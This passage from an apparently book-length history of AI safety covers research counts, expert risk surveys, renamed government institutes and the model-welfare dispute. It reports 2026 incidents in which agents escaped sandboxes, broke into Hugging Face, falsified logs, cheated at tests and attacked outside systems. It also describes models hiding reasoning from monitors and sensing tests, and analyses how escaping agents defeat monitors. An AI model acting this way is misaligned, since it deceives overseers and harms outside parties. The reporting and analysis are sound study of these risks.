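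"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not disown speculative risks. It cited Bostrom's book, gave reasons for preferring ordinary examples and predicted that the problems would matter more as AI became more capable. But it made the subject acceptable partly by agreeing with critics that talk of superintelligence was too vague.

### How much of the field works on safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the best recent count of safety research, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by their titles and abstracts. It counted work on the risks of advanced or misaligned AI as safety and put papers on fairness, or on the truthfulness and reliability of models, in other categories. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures cover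 only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

Most of these papers are about problems that matter even if nobody ever builds a superhuman machine. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers across all years. Interpretability, training methods, resistance to hostile inputs and attempts to provoke bad behaviour together make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Only 48 papers, or 2 per cent, are mainly about scheming and deception, about controlling a model that may be working against its overseers, or about models deliberately trained to misbehave. Much work on those subjects appears in preprints and blog posts, which the study did not count.

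Most of the growth comes from outside the organisations that built the field. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had such a link, or 16 per cent. The researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of these links, and including them would raise the figure to about 17 per cent. Most of the newcomers therefore did not need Open Philanthropy's money to take up the subject.

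Older counts are not directly comparable. Georgetown University researchers found that safety made up 2 per cent of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, but they looked at a far wider range of papers.

Official recognition has also grown. AAAI, whose 2009 panel was sceptical that humans would lose control of AI, held a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Academics, company researchers and officials agreed on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its steering committee included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

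### What researchers think of the danger

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in this period, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

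Attendees at a public event on the subject at Harvard were asked nearly the same question before it started, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly, so the result mainly shows how widely answers vary with who takes the survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of a panel with wider expertise. In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel estimated that if companies and governments took no additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous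 capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The answers therefore cannot be compared with estimates of extinction. They are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least

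1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

The panel probably did not believe this, because many of the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, falls under at least two of them. If all the risks were aspects of the same few events, the total could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief and warn against reading them as measured frequencies.

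Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. If learning the arguments makes people worry, that would be a reason to discount some of the scepticism. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

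### Two research communities

Work on the present harms of AI, usually called AI ethics, has grown alongside AI safety, but the two groups of researchers seldom collaborate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the study, Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then removed irrelevant ones with a language model. They labelled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

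They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined people in the same category. About 27 per cent of these authors wrote only on safety, 22 per cent wrote only on ethics and 51 per cent were mixed. If they had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been roughly

0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38,

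or 38 per cent. The separation is real, but the large mixed group shows that many researchers have used ideas from both sides. The links between the communities are also fragile, because 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of them.

Roytburg and Miller suggest two reasons for the split. Ethics researchers often see talk of extinction as a distraction, and safety researchers often find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system. Ng and others once made a similar complaint about superintelligence, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* answered it with examples that programmers could test. Ethics researchers have likewise developed measures of bias in data and models, but many of them think the main remedies lie outside the software, in law and in who helps design it.

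### The attacks on "doomers" and the renamed institutes

As more researchers took AI safety seriously, some investors and politicians tried to discredit it. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called concern about AI risk a cult and compared some of its advocates to bootleggers, who had profited from Prohibition. This was boundary-work, but he also argued that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone. That argument has the same weakness as Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener, because the cleaning robot can leave the office dirty without wanting anything.

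At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

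The AI Security Institute continued to study the risk of losing control of AI in its later work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still described the institute as "dedicated to AI safety and security research". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) listed autonomous behaviour among the areas the institute tested, alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems might become harder to check and investigate. The same month it announced closer work with an Australian counterpart that still has "safety" in its name.

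In the British change, officials kept the institute's work on the speculative risk of machines escaping control and ruled out a focus on bias, which already affects people. Nanotechnology regulators did the reverse, keeping nanoparticles within their work and leaving out assemblers.

The American change went further. In March 2025 Wired reported that the US AI Safety Institute had sent its outside partners a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The agreement also made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

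The renamed centre continued to test models. In September 2025 it reported that software agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. But the Commerce Department had told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Those are sensible priorities for a small office, but under this rule the centre can exclude any speculative risk without examining it.

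Removing words from an agreement excludes a subject without answering the concerns it raises. Wired's report does not show whether any researcher stopped a project as a result, and machine-learning researchers are not known to have asked for the change. The stated motive was national competitiveness, so the episode resembles Congress's rewriting of the nanotechnology bill more than the cryobiologists' vote to protect their reputation.

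### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI test, a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, actually did what the imaginary cleaning robot had done. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on an independent investigation. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, were trying to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They built a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They then used stolen passwords and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, where they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would raise their scores. They also altered their logs to hide what they had done.

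On 18 August OpenAI paused some of its AI training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the company's highest category of risk for hacking.

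A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it lasted until 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required" before any company continued a major training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

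The British AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's hacking tests went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute had given them internet access to make the test realistic. It paused its most dangerous tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, and was able to resume most of its work by October. In another case, the institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking test. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

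Monitoring has become important because developers cannot yet guarantee how agents will behave. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". Companies therefore use one model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and to block it before it does harm. In tests of new models before release, the researchers found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases, so its good behaviour in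 such tests is less reassuring.

A monitor is a second barrier behind a sealed test environment, as weakened bacteria were behind laboratory walls. Suppose that an agent escapes its environment in 1 run out of 1,000 and that the monitor misses 1 escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 100,000. But unlike bacteria, which could not learn to defeat both barriers, the Hugging Face agents were skilled enough both to break out and to falsify their logs. If every agent that can escape can also fool the monitor, unnoticed escapes occur in 1 run out of 1,000, and the monitor adds nothing.

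Since these incidents, agents that break out of tests, deceive their operators and attack outside computers are no longer speculative. But none of the incidents involved a lasting loss of control or came close to causing extinction, so fears of those outcomes still depend on capabilities that nobody has shown.

### The dispute over model welfare

The possibility that AI models can suffer is now a speculative risk at the edge of AI safety itself. If they could, companies running millions of copies might cause harm on an enormous scale, but nobody has shown that any model feels anything. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only two papers on the subject at the main conferences. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about it but left the answers out of their main chart, explaining that their scale of harms did not cover harm to an AI and that experts had struggled to adapt it.

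Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its AI models matter morally. The constitution it published in January 2026 to shape its Claude models says the company is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Anthropic interviewed an older model about its preferences before retiring it, and then gave it a blog. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that in October the company banned users from sustained and needless cruelty to its models.

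Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has campaigned against this approach. In an August 2025 essay (excerpted in Willison, 2025), he argued that companies should build AI that minimises "markers of consciousness" and never claims to suffer. The Key Executives, a business site, reported that he also called the study of AI consciousness "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He answered "No. Not while I'm around" when a podcast host asked him in December 2026 whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' welfare as Anthropic does.

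Suleyman gave his reasons at length in September 2026. His best argument is that Anthropic's evidence is circular, because the company trains Claude to be uncertain about its own moral status and then treats that uncertainty as a hint of an inner life. He is right that the model's statements are not evidence of consciousness if training would produce them either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is conscious. If training would make it express uncertainty 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was conscious, hearing it do so should leave the estimate at 5 per cent. But the same reasoning applies to the models Suleyman wants. A model trained to deny having feelings would do so whether or not it had any, so its denial would not be evidence either.

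He also argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it seems to have evolved to help organisms stay alive. This argument is scientific and relevant, and some neuroscientists share it. Suleyman admits that the science "is not settled", yet he opens his essay by flatly stating that AIs are not conscious. Smalley made the same leap when he had good objections to assemblers but concluded "never".

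His third concern is control. He thinks agents like those in the Hugging Face incident would be far more dangerous if they believed humans were violating their rights. This may be a good reason not to train models to believe that, but it is not a reason to think they lack feelings, because the concern would apply equally if they had them.

Suleyman is both answering the concern and trying to exclude it. Unlike the cryobiologists when they rejected the research on dogs, he has published arguments that others can check. But he has also called research into the concern dangerous, and that research is the only way to find out whether he is right about biology. Both sides have commercial interests, though these do not settle whether Claude can feel. Microsoft sells AI as a tool and would face awkward questions if its tools had rights, while Anthropic gains attention from the suggestion that its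 product might have an inner life.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) opposes legal personhood for AI without dismissing the possibility of artificial consciousness. It argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that even a conscious model would lack the kind of consciousness personhood requires, partly because modern systems often run as swarms. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, so this case against AI rights comes from within the AI safety movement.

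Robert Long runs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that has interviewed Claude about its welfare. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compares such interviews to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. Long agrees that the answers deserve little trust now, but he thinks they may become more meaningful as models improve, and that asking sets a good precedent in case a later model is conscious.

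In 2009 the AAAI panel advised researchers to reassure the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman now cites that risk as a reason to keep another speculative risk off the agenda.

### Companies that warn about what they build

In both the 1974 moratorium and OpenAI's pauses, people who worked with a technology stopped some of their own experiments. But Berg and his colleagues asked every laboratory in the world to stop, whereas OpenAI paused only its own work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival companies in September 2026.

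The nanotechnology and cryonics cases are less helpful for understanding AI, because AI companies describe their products as potentially catastrophic and still attract investment. These companies are also more consistent than nanotechnology enthusiasts were, since they say both the benefits and the dangers will be enormous.

Critics think this consistency is good for business. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. Siddiqui, who was also sceptical of OpenAI, noted that while it was discussing a safety pause, it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training could free computers for paying customers, and a joint pause would hold back rivals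 too. Neither point shows that OpenAI paused for commercial reasons, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened whatever the company's motives were.

The charge of self-interest is weaker against people who do not sell models. The British institute reported that its own agents had misbehaved, which was embarrassing for a body that exists to test AI safely, although its budget also depends on AI seeming dangerous. Five-sixths of the 2026 safety papers showed no link to the known safety organisations and funders, so the companies do not control the whole field.

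AI companies have more control over the evidence than the biologists of the 1970s had. Any well-equipped laboratory could test whether *E. coli* K12 survived in the gut, but outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its maker lets them. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later helped found Anthropic, and their co-author John Schulman was already a co-founder of OpenAI. Some of the people who brought AI safety into machine learning have thus helped build the companies that decide who may examine the most powerful models.
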